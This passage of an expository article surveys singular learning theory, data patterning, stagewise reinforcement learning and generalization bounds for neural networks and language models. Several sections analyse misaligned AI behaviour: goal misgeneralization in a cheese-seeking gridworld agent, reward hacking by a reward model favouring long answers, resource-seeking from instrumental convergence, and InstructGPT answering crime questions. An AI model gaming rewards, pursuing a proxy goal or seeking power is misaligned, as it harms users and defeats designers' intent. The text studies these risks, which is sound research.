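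The network has 18 parameters, so the classical penalty would be 9 log n for any solution. The hexagon is free only to rotate as a whole, which leaves 17 constrained directions and an LLC of 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon also leaves the neglected input's arrow and bias free, which is three more parameters, so its LLC is 14/2 = 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.06874 and the hexagon's is 0.04819. Chen and colleagues added an estimate of the prior's influence to the formula and calculated that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at n = 601.

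They then sampled the posterior with a standard method, using ten random datasets at each sample size, and sorted the samples by shape. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. The test is unusually direct because the prediction uses no quantity fitted to the outcome. It tests Bayesian inference and involves no gradient training.

Chen and colleagues trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-sided arrangement. The loss often stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, and each plateau matched a polygon from their classification. The estimated LLC rose at each drop, so the network moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to more complex, accurate ones, as the posterior does when n grows. But only a handful of 30 such runs made this kind of jump, and none of their SGD experiments went from pentagon to hexagon, the switch they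 had confirmed in the posterior.

Chen and colleagues argue that SGD may be unable to cross between two regions of parameter space if they are too far apart or the barrier between them is too high. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every jump SGD makes has a corresponding Bayesian phase transition. Their analysis supports this for most of the jumps they observed but is inconclusive for two. The corresponding Bayesian transitions for those two would happen at sample sizes so small that slight errors in the estimated coefficients determine the result.

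### Stages in small transformers

Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in language models in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They trained a two-layer transformer, with eight attention heads per layer and about 3 million parameters, to predict text from a large public collection, and tracked its estimated LLC over 50,000 training steps. Murfet told Filan that the model learned different things in four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve. It first learned which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and then induction, the ability to continue a phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the same text.

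These stages are consistent with a tradeoff in which the network becomes more complex as it gains accuracy, but they don't confirm the formula as the polygons do. Nobody can calculate a transformer's critical sample sizes in advance, and the stages occur over training steps, whereas the formula concerns the number of examples. Other theories also predict learning in stages.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer match, in which Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. The networks first approached a solution that generalizes, with a lower estimated LLC, and later settled on one that memorizes, with a higher LLC. A posterior would concentrate on these solutions in the same order as n grew.

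### Susceptibilities and patterning

If the data shape the loss surface, changing the data should change which solutions the posterior prefers. A susceptibility measures this effect for a small change in the data. Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced the measure for neural networks in 2025. They borrowed it from physics, where a susceptibility describes, for example, how a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field.

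To find the susceptibility of an attention head to one word in one context, researchers freeze the rest of the network and sample the head's weights from the posterior around their trained values. For each sample, they record the head's effect on the average loss and the loss on that word. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between that effect and the amount by which the word's loss exceeds the average loss. It estimates, without retraining, how giving the word slightly more weight in the data would change the head's tolerance for variation. In the 3-million-parameter transformer, Baker and colleagues found that one of the main patterns in the resulting table of susceptibilities linked repeated phrases to the heads that perform induction.

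Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. Let χ be the table of susceptibilities, dh a small change in the weights of the training examples, and dμ the resulting change in the network's measured structure. Then

dμ = χ dh

and the smallest change in the data that produces a desired dμ is χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that may not have one.

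Their first experiment used the same small transformer architecture. They multiplied the loss on the words associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models for each setting. With a factor of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With factors of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier, and models trained with 4 often had three, compared with one or sometimes two with a factor of 1. The result confirms that the susceptibilities had picked out the right words, but it is not very surprising that a model learns copying more slowly when repeated phrases don't count toward the loss.

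The second experiment is more informative because it is not obvious from the data what to change. Transformers learned to tell whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a model could get a perfect score by either checking the nesting or counting. Wang and Murfet used the left-out strings to see which rule each model had learned. A model that checks the nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while a model that counts accepts them and scores near 0. On average, 100 models trained on the original data scored 0.310.

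Wang and Murfet then measured how each training string affected the LLC of models that had learned each rule. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end raised the LLC of the nesting solution and hardly affected that of the counting solution. Both rules reject these strings, so adding more of them gives no direct evidence for either rule. When Wang and Murfet added more of them and retrained 100 models, all 100 learned to count, with an average score of 0.004.

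They also tried to push models the other way, with strings chosen to make counting more complex. The average score rose to 0.497, as they had hoped, but the new strings had instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of the nesting solution more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory is accurate only for tiny changes in the data and that theirs were too large. The method predicted the direction of the change in both cases, but its explanation was right in only one.

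### The case for alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment depends on this link between data and internal structure. Most current alignment methods, such as training on examples of good answers or on people's preferences between answers, work by changing the training data. Models that fit that data equally well can still differ internally and behave differently in other situations, and testing can miss the difference because tests also cover only some cases.

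Under the free energy formula, a simpler solution that gets some cases wrong can be preferred to the intended behaviour, even when the data specify that behaviour perfectly, in the sense that it has the lowest possible loss. This happens when n / log n is less than the gap in LLC divided by the gap in loss. Large training sets make this condition harder to meet but don't rule it out. With a billion examples and an LLC gap of 1,000, the simpler solution is preferred if its average loss is less than about 0.00002 higher. A model that handles a dangerous situation badly might stay below that threshold if the situation came up only once in 100,000 examples, even if the loss in each such case were as high as 1.

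Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that this is a proof of concept, and that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters where the posterior concentrates. They also answer two objections to the whole programme. The first is that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for making models more capable. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to extreme pressures. The second is that the link between data, structure and behaviour is too complicated to understand. They reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models with fairly simple tools, but concede that the degree of understanding that safety requires may be out of reach.

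The steam engine comparison shows that theory can become necessary, but not that SLT will be the useful theory. So far, researchers have mostly used SLT to detect things they could also have found by testing a model repeatedly during training. Patterning is the best candidate for a use beyond this, but the largest model it was tested on had 3 million parameters.

### Objections to the theory

Joar Skalse argued in a 2023 criticism of SLT that a bias towards low LLC can't by itself explain why neural networks prefer simple functions. The LLC measures how much of parameter space a solution takes up, so explaining a network's preference for certain solutions by their low LLC is nearly circular.

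Lau and colleagues accept this and illustrate it with a model that has a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

where f₁ is something simple, such as copying the input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 for the simple function and 1/16 for the lookup table. For any w below 0.56, the model is at least 99% lookup table, while only the top 0.13% of the range makes it at least 99% copying. This model is biased towards the more complicated function. Lau and colleagues reply that real networks aren't like this, since their parameters act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. That is plausible but unproven, and they leave it to future work. The evidence that networks favour simple functions still comes from measurements such as those of Valle Pérez and colleagues.

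The theory describes Bayesian learning, and the evidence that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling is good only for coarse comparisons. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best understood method for singular models, which is a reason to study it but not evidence about SGD. Wang and Murfet state the correspondence as a hypothesis and say their results support it, because data changes they derived from the posterior had the predicted effects on networks trained with SGD. The parentheses experiment supports the hypothesis, at least for small transformers that can reach either of two solutions. The missing jump from pentagon to hexagon is evidence against the stronger claim that SGD always ends up where the posterior does.

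Another difficulty is that the free energy formula holds as n goes to infinity, while a phase transition happens at a particular finite n, where the neglected terms may matter. They did in the toy model, where omitting the prior's contribution puts the calculated switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples instead of 601. Chen and colleagues agree that theory alone may not settle whether the formula is accurate at a given n, so they check by experiment. That works for a network with 18 parameters, but sampling the full posterior of a large language model is infeasible.

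Filan raised a related doubt with Murfet, noting that the loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, without the plateaus and drops seen in toy models. Murfet replied that structure can form inside a model in stages without affecting the overall loss much, as in the 3-million-parameter transformer. He considers it reasonable to expect the same in larger models, but he said it was still unknown whether phase transitions matter in very large ones.

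## Singular learning theory applied to reinforcement-learning agents

Singular learning theory grew out of prediction problems, in which the data are fixed and each example has a right answer. A reinforcement-learning agent gets rewards instead of right answers, and its behaviour determines what data it sees. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to such agents. The paper proves a theorem about an idealized learner and compares the theorem's predictions with a small network that learns to steer a mouse towards cheese.

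The posterior in this work is over the parameters of policies, where a policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. A policy that loses little reward gets a high weight. Unlike the ideal bandit player's posterior over the payout rates of the levers, this one doesn't describe the agent's surroundings. So the theory is about which agent training produces, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that a trained agent reasons like a Bayesian.

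### Turning regret into probability

The data are trajectories, which are complete records of the observations and actions in one episode. Elliott and colleagues define the regret of a trajectory τ as

g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ)

where r(τ) is the discounted reward it earned and V*(s₀) is the best expected reward from its starting state s₀. Suppose the mouse starts five steps from the cheese, finding the cheese pays 1, and each step after the first multiplies the payment by 0.98. The best possible return is 0.98⁴, or 0.922. A mouse that takes nine steps earns 0.851 and has a regret of 0.072, while a mouse that never arrives has a regret of 0.922.

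Bayes' rule needs a probability for each piece of data, and regret isn't a probability. Elliott and colleagues therefore use a principle from control theory, which they trace to Rudolf Kalman and Emanuel Todorov, that makes probability proportional to exp(−cost). Under this principle, the nine-step trajectory multiplies a policy's weight by 0.93, and the failed one by 0.40.

This works directly only for the policy that produced the trajectory. A learner must also score other policies, and during training most of its past data come from earlier versions of itself. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. If an earlier policy moved left three times with probability 0.5 each, and the candidate policy would do so with probability 0.8 each, the trajectory counts 1.6³, or about 4.1, times as much for the candidate. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both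 policies and cancel, so the learner doesn't need to know them. The estimated regret of parameters w after n trajectories is

G_n(w) = (1/n) × Σ over i of [ q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ) ] × g(τᵢ)

where q_w(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under parameters w, and wᵢ are the parameters that produced trajectory i. On average this equals the true regret G(w), whichever policies gathered the data. The generalized posterior is then

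p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nβ G_n(w)) × φ(w)

where φ is the prior and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly regret counts.

The gradient of G_n also gives the update in REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, when REINFORCE uses the same importance weights. The posterior and gradient training therefore use the same objective. Elliott and colleagues say it is an open challenge to relate where the posterior concentrates to where SGD goes.

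### Why the theorem excludes luck

Their theorem has the same form as Watanabe's, with regret in place of loss. Near a policy whose regret is a local minimum, and with β = 1,

F ≈ n G_n + λ log n

where G_n is the estimated regret at that minimum and λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC). As in prediction, the posterior can switch from a simple policy to a more complex and accurate one as n grows.

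The main assumption is that no reachable trajectory earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. An optimal policy must then earn exactly that return with probability 1, because no episode can earn more to offset one that earns less. The assumption holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The starting state may still be random, because each trajectory is compared with the best expected return from its own starting state. If every trajectory were compared with the average over starting states, a mouse that started next to the cheese would exceed that average.

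A slippery floor would break the assumption. If the mouse sometimes slid two cells instead of one, a lucky slide would bring it to the cheese sooner than the best policy manages on average, and the regret of that trajectory would be negative. Two equally good policies could then have different estimated regrets by chance. Multiplied by n, such a difference typically grows like √n. For a million trajectories, √n is 1,000 while log n is about 14, so chance could matter more than complexity. Elliott and colleagues say that going much beyond deterministic environments will need new techniques.

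Hidden information causes a similar problem. In the two-lever game, the payout rates are part of the starting state, so V*(s₀) is the return of a player who already knows them. No learner can match that player in every game, so no network can represent a policy with zero regret in this sense. The theorem as it stands therefore does not cover exploration problems, which are a large part of agent theory.

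The theorem has further conditions at policies that are locally best but not optimal, which are the ones that matter for a misaligned agent. At these policies, the noise in the regret estimate must shrink along with the true difference in regret between the policy and its neighbours. This follows from the main assumption at optimal policies but has to be verified elsewhere, and Elliott and colleagues don't verify it for the suboptimal policies in their experiment. The proof also requires smooth networks, while their network uses ReLU units, which aren't smooth at zero. These gaps may be harmless, but they mean the experiment tests an analogy with the theorem rather than a case of it.

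### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The experiment is a simplified version of one that researchers designed to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In capability misgeneralization, the agent becomes incompetent instead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters. If an agent plans with a biased model of reward, improving its model of the world can make things worse, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

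Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the original definition of goal misgeneralization, and the original experiments on it, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on Procgen, a collection of games that a program generates in endless variations so that agents learn skills that carry over to new levels. The agents still failed when the researchers slightly modified the games. More varied training helped them distinguish the reward from proxies that had merely accompanied it in training. Langosco and colleagues suggested that the main cause was an inductive bias towards simple solutions, but they had no formula for the strength of that bias.

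*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward. The trained agent goes to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else.

They compared the usual training objective, which maximizes expected reward over the training levels, with minimax expected regret, which minimizes the agent's largest regret on any level. They proved that goal misgeneralization can occur when an agent approximately maximizes expected reward but not when it approximately achieves minimax regret. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 10,000, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.0001 in expected reward, so it approximately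 maximizes expected reward. But its regret is 1 on a level where the cheese is directly below the mouse, however rare that level is.

In their grid experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized, while methods that choose training levels by estimated regret were more robust. Those methods didn't always find a minimax-regret policy, so the guarantee applies more to the objective than to the algorithms. It also doesn't cover situations that the designer left out of the possible levels.

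### Opposing staircases

Elliott and colleagues removed the maze, so their mouse moves up, down, left or right in an open grid of 11 by 11 cells with a wall around it. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. There are 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, few enough to calculate the regret of any policy exactly. The cheese appears in a random cell with probability α, the mixing parameter, and otherwise in the top-left corner.

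The policy is a convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes. Each REINFORCE update used 9,600 games running in parallel, and a full run had 8,138 updates, or about five billion moves. Elliott and colleagues predicted from the theory that regret would plateau and then drop suddenly, several times over, and that the LLC would rise at each drop. The prediction about the LLC is more distinctive, because researchers had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in stages.

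They trained 25 agents with α = 0.6 and a discount factor of γ = 0.98. Most went through the phases below.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | Heads for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

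Regret fell in steps, and the LLC estimate jumped at each one. The agent went from simple policies that perform badly to complex policies that perform well, as the theory predicts.

The LLC estimate seems to measure something other than regret, even though it tends to rise as regret falls. In every run, the estimate gradually fell during phase 3 although regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy. They also tested whether the average values of the two quantities in the three phases lie on a straight line, and rejected this with p ≈ 0.0001, using the 23 runs in which they detected all three phases. That test rules out only a linear relation. The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the steps either, since it rose steadily throughout.

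The stepwise progression through phases depends on the settings. Elliott and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 because these gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, agents went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. If the cheese is always in a random cell, going to the corner has no advantage and the intermediate phases don't appear.

Across settings, with 14 or 15 runs each, a simple formula fitted the number of updates before the move from phase 1 to phase 2b:

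updates ≈ −180 + 688 α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

The error was at most about 9%. The γ term makes sense, because a high γ reduces the penalty for delay, so the agent gains less by leaving phase 1's wandering path. The α term is harder to explain. Elliott and colleagues argue that randomly placed cheese increases the incentive to leave phase 1, yet agents with a higher α left it later. The tradeoff between regret and complexity appears to predict the order of the phases better than their timing.

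### How much the numbers mean

Elliott and colleagues estimate the LLC with the sampling method of Lau and colleagues, using regret instead of loss. They set nβ to 1,000, so the estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret among the sampled networks. The phase 3 estimate of 329 means that the sampled networks had, on average, 0.33 more regret than the trained one. The best possible average return in this environment is about 0.86, so the sampled policies were much worse than the trained policy, whereas the LLC concerns parameters that are almost equally good.

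Regret also has an upper limit, since a mouse can't do worse than never finding the cheese. A good policy's regret can therefore increase more than a bad one's, which could by itself raise the estimate for later phases. Elliott and colleagues warn that the sampler can drift into generic bad policies for this reason, and they tuned it to avoid that. The ranking of the phases is probably right because the differences are large, but the specific values are less reliable.

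The timing can be checked roughly against the free energy formula. Elliott and colleagues propose the number of trajectories seen so far as the closest match for n. When the cheese is in a random cell, the phase 2b mouse misses it about 71% of the time. At α = 0.6, this gives a regret gap between phases 2b and 3 of about 0.37, and the LLC gap is 202.5. The posterior should therefore switch to phase 3 when n / log n reaches 202.5/0.37, or about 550, which means n ≈ 4,600. That is less than half of the first batch. But in the run they show in detail, the agent was still not heading for the cheese after 2,000 updates, or 19 million trajectories.

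Setting β to about 0.0005 instead of 1 would remove this mismatch, but the theory doesn't specify which value corresponds to SGD. The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary. If the cheese gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, every regret would be ten times larger and the LLCs would stay the same, so the posterior would switch much earlier even though the best policy hadn't changed. Prediction doesn't have this problem, because a log probability has a natural scale. A stricter test would fit β to one transition and use it to predict the other. The experiment supports only the qualitative picture, which is all that Elliott and colleagues claim.

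### When the simpler policy wins

The alignment argument is the one that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues made for prediction, with regret in place of loss. Suppose that an aligned policy has the lowest possible regret, and that a misaligned policy has a regret higher by δG and an LLC lower by δλ. The posterior prefers the misaligned policy when

δλ > (n / log n) × δG

With n = 1 million trajectories, n / log n is about 72,400. If the regret gap is 0.001, the posterior favors the misaligned policy when its local learning coefficient is lower by more than about 72.

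Such differences may be realistic, since the LLC gap between the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies in the gridworld was about 200, well above 72. The designer would get a regret gap of 0.001 by putting the cheese in a random cell in about one level out of 620. If the LLCs stayed the same, the posterior would still favour the corner-seeking policy after a million trajectories, and would switch to the cheese-seeking policy only after about three million.

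This is close to goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues defined it, since the agent would earn nearly full reward in training and fail when the cheese moved. The plateau in the actual experiment is a weaker example. With α = 0.6, the corner-seeking mouse earns only about 57% of the best possible return, so its designer would notice the problem from the training reward alone. Elliott and colleagues correctly say that an agent would be "misaligned" if training stopped at that point, but training is unlikely to stop there.

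The argument matters for agent theory because, as Elliott and colleagues point out, alignment guarantees usually assume that training comes close enough to an optimal policy, and that the optimal policy is safe. On their account, an agent that falls slightly short may have a different kind of policy that happens to lose little reward, rather than a rougher version of the optimal policy that more training would refine. According to the formula, the remedy is more data or a larger regret gap. Minimax-regret training enlarges the gap by concentrating on the levels where pursuing the wrong goal loses a lot of reward, which would otherwise count for little because they are rare.

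The LLC might also help detect the problem. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated it using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret, so reward can't be used to tell them apart. The estimate often spiked or changed slope when the agent moved from one phase to the other. If this signal were reliable, researchers could detect a change of goal without a test in which the two goals conflict. But these estimates varied far more than the ordinary ones, both within and between runs, so the evidence is preliminary.

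### From the gridworld to language models

Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to several cases they haven't tested, including reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing what its designers wanted. A reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, might learn that longer answers are better because that rule is simpler than a real understanding of quality. This conjecture uses only the original formula for prediction, so it doesn't depend on the assumption about luck. It still needs evidence that the length rule has a much lower LLC, and Elliott and colleagues didn't measure the LLC of any reward model.

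Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as acquiring resources. An agent trained in many environments could learn a tailored policy for each. Elliott and colleagues suggest that "acquire resources first" might be simpler to represent than all the tailored policies, so the posterior could put more weight on it even if its regret is higher. The best-known theorems about power-seeking concern optimal policies, whereas this argument would apply to suboptimal agents. One general policy is plausibly simpler than many tailored ones, and in the gridworld the policies that mostly ignored the cheese did have lower LLCs. But going to a corner is very different from acquiring resources, and tailored policies might share so much structure across environments that they add little complexity.

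Goal misgeneralization in language models is also largely conjecture. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes one speculative example, in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned to be helpful in general, and that its reward was not at fault. The behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether this explanation is correct or the reward was at fault after all.

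Elliott and colleagues leave larger agents, including language models trained with reinforcement learning, to future work. Compute is one obstacle, since estimating the LLC of a single checkpoint took about five GPU hours, compared with three hours to train the whole agent. The theorem's assumptions may be less of an obstacle than they first appear. When a language model answers a single prompt, each step only adds the model's output to the text, so the environment is deterministic and the prompt is a random starting state. But the theorem would also require that the network be able to give the highest-scoring answer to every prompt, which is unrealistic for hard questions. The theorem doesn't yet apply to a model that searches the web or talks to people, because those settings involve chance and hidden information.

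## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds for large networks

Compression bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds put an upper limit on how many mistakes a particular trained network will make on new data, whereas the free energy formula only ranks the solutions that training might reach. The bounds apply whatever method produced the network, so they don't depend on whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. A bound is non-vacuous if it is tighter than what guessing would guarantee, and most bounds for neural networks fail this test, some by many orders of magnitude.

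### From one classifier to all of them

Suppose someone picks a classifier h before seeing any data and then tests it on n independent examples. Let R(h) be its true error rate and R̂(h) its error rate on the examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured rate is too low by t or more:

P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

With 10,000 examples, the chance that it is too low by 2 percentage points is at most exp(−8), or about 0.0003.

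The error rate on training data is less trustworthy, because training chooses the network for doing well on those same examples, and in a huge collection of networks some will do well by luck. The remedy is to make the inequality hold for every network that training could have chosen. The chance that it fails for at least one of them is no more than the sum of the individual chances. So, before seeing the data, give each network a prior weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. If δ is the total chance of failure that one will accept, let network h use up δP(h) of it. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives

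R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for all the networks at once, including the one selected by training. If the loss takes values in an interval of length Δ instead of [0, 1], the square root is multiplied by Δ.

The weights P(h) can be based on file sizes. If networks are stored using a code in which no file is the beginning of another, a network h with a file of ℓ bits can be given the weight 2^−ℓ, and the weights never add up to more than 1. Then ln 1/P(h) is ℓ × ln 2, which is the file's length in nats (a bit is about 0.69 nats). The result is a compression bound equal to the training error plus a penalty that grows with the square root of the file's length.

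### A prior that need not be true

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) start from Solomonoff's prior, which is based on the length of the shortest program that produces a network. Nobody can compute that length in general, but the size of the file from any real compressor, plus a few bits to encode that size, gives an upper limit on it. Using this upper limit makes the penalty larger, so the bound remains valid.

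AIXI uses this kind of prior as its beliefs about the world, whereas a compression bound uses it only to divide the allowed probability of failure among the hypotheses. The bound holds whatever process generated the labels, and a badly chosen prior makes it loose but not false. It therefore doesn't need realizability, but it does need independent examples and new data from the same distribution as the training data.

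PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument to networks with random parameters. Training produces a distribution Q over networks, and each use of the system draws a network from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give David McAllester's version for errors between 0 and 1:

average of R over Q ≤ average of R̂ over Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

Here KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks drawn from Q. If Q puts all its weight on one network h, the KL is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound reduces to the compression bound with a slightly larger logarithm. If Q is the prior restricted to a region that holds a millionth of the prior's weight, the KL is ln 1,000,000, or about 14, however many parameters the network has. A solution that tolerates many changes to its parameters therefore has a small penalty, for much the same reason that a low local learning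 coefficient lowers its free energy.

The literature calls Q the posterior, but it doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule, and any training method may produce it.

### The ImageNet example

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, imagine a network that classifies 90% of the training images and 70% of new images correctly, and that compresses to 30 KiB. That is 245,760 bits, or about 170,000 nats. With δ = 5%, the penalty is

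√[ (170,000 + 3) / 2,400,000 ] ≈ 0.27

The 3 is ln 1/δ, so asking for more confidence barely loosens the bound. Adding the 10% training error gives a bound of about 37%, while the true error is 30%.

The compressed size they actually reached was 350 KiB, nearly twelve times as large. They started from a 5.93 MiB version of MobileNet, a network designed for devices with little computing power. Removing 67% of its parameters and rounding the rest to a short list of allowed values reduced it to 452 KiB. The network also kept its accuracy when they added random noise to the remaining weights, and counting this tolerance through the KL term saved another 102 KiB.

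For 350 KiB the simple formula gives a penalty of 0.91. Adding the compressed network's 35% error rate on the training images gives a useless bound of 126%. Zhou and colleagues used a formula by Olivier Catoni that is much tighter when the penalty is large, and obtained a bound of 96.5%, compared with an error rate of 99.9% for random guessing. If a prediction counts as correct when the true category is among the network's five best guesses, their bound is 89%, compared with 99.5% for random guessing. These bounds apply to the compressed network with noise in its weights, not to the MobileNet they started from.

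Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for the MNIST handwritten digits in 2017, also for networks with random weights, but they retrained their networks to minimize the bound. Zhou and colleagues used ordinary training and an existing compression method. On MNIST, they compressed a network of 431,000 parameters to an effective 6.23 KiB and obtained a bound of 46% on the error rate.

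In 2022 Lotfi and others trained image networks in a form that is easy to compress. They kept the random starting weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short vector w, with the full weights given by θ₀ + Pw for a fixed random matrix P. A seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the compressed file needs little more than a rounded copy of w. Lotfi and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as the tightest then available for modern image networks.

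### Language models

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as a single example. The usual log-probability loss has no upper limit, so they mix the model's prediction with a small share α of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 1%, the loss on a token can't exceed log₂(50,000/0.01), or about 22 bits.

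The bound for a compressed model with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. Four larger models, of up to 849 million parameters, had slightly better bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 on the same data. But these compressed models perform poorly. The compressed GPT-2 small had a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text and often wrote ungrammatical sentences, while an ordinary GPT-2 small had a loss of 4.35 bits. The bound for the ordinary model is 70.76 bits, far above the loss from uniform guessing.

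The penalty is so large because there are few documents compared with tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which covers dependent sequences in which each term averages zero given everything before it. The difference between the loss on the actual next token and the expected loss given the preceding text has this property, so n can be the number of tokens. With the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber dataset, even a model file of many gigabytes has a moderate penalty. The paper could therefore use LLaMA 2 models that others had compressed to 2 bits per parameter after ordinary training.

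| Model | Bound on next-token error | Penalty for 2 bits per parameter | Error left after subtracting the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 47.5% | About 6 points | About 41% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 47.9% | About 9 points | About 39% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 58.3% | About 20 points | About 38% |

The last two columns come from putting 2 bits per parameter into the formula. The larger models fit the data better, but their penalty grows faster than their error falls, so the best model has the worst bound.

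Such bounds can reflect longer-range patterns in language, not only its simplest statistics. GPT-2 small, with its weights rounded, had a bound of 7.6 bits, lower than the same bound for tables of how often each token follows the preceding ones. The best table used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. A table using four had a bound of 22.4 bits because it takes so much space to store.

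Using tokens narrows the guarantee. It covers the average loss when the next token is redrawn for every context in the training data, but it doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative because a fixed context often has many plausible continuations. Across GPT-2 models of several sizes, estimates of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This supports their choice of quantity but doesn't guarantee performance on those tasks.

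### Shorter codes from the training process

Storing a network's parameters directly wastes space if the network has learned less than they could hold. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead. It trains a teacher on real data alongside a student on text that the student itself generates. At each step, the student proposes random batches of text, and the procedure selects one so that the selected batch is distributed like the teacher's text. The student then trains on that batch. A shared random seed reproduces the proposals, so the code records only the selected batch's index. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits per step, which is very little when the two models agree. Anyone with the seed, the starting student and the list of indices can rerun the training and obtain exactly the same final student.

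The saving matters most for models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common recipe for making the best use of computing power. Let C be the length of the code in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Leaving out a negligible term for confidence, the bound is

loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies. The earlier record, by Finzi and others in 2025, relied on storing 4 bits per parameter. Then C is 4 × 0.69/20 = 0.139, and with V at about 50,000 the penalty is at least 2.0 nats per token. Qiu and colleagues needed close to 1 bit per parameter, which brings the minimum penalty down to about 0.64. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, and GPT-2 small's loss is about 3.

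In the experiments, the number of bits per parameter also fell as models grew, so the bound improved with size. If this continues, the bound on the gap between training and test loss will eventually vanish, but that extrapolates from models of up to about a billion parameters. When training made many passes over 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened while the training loss kept falling, as happens when a model starts to memorize. A bound based on a fixed code length per parameter can't show this change.

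The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher, although the student's loss stays close to the teacher's. For most of the file, Qiu and colleagues calculated how long the code would be without producing it, because finding the right proposal takes time that grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

### Bounds for the network as trained

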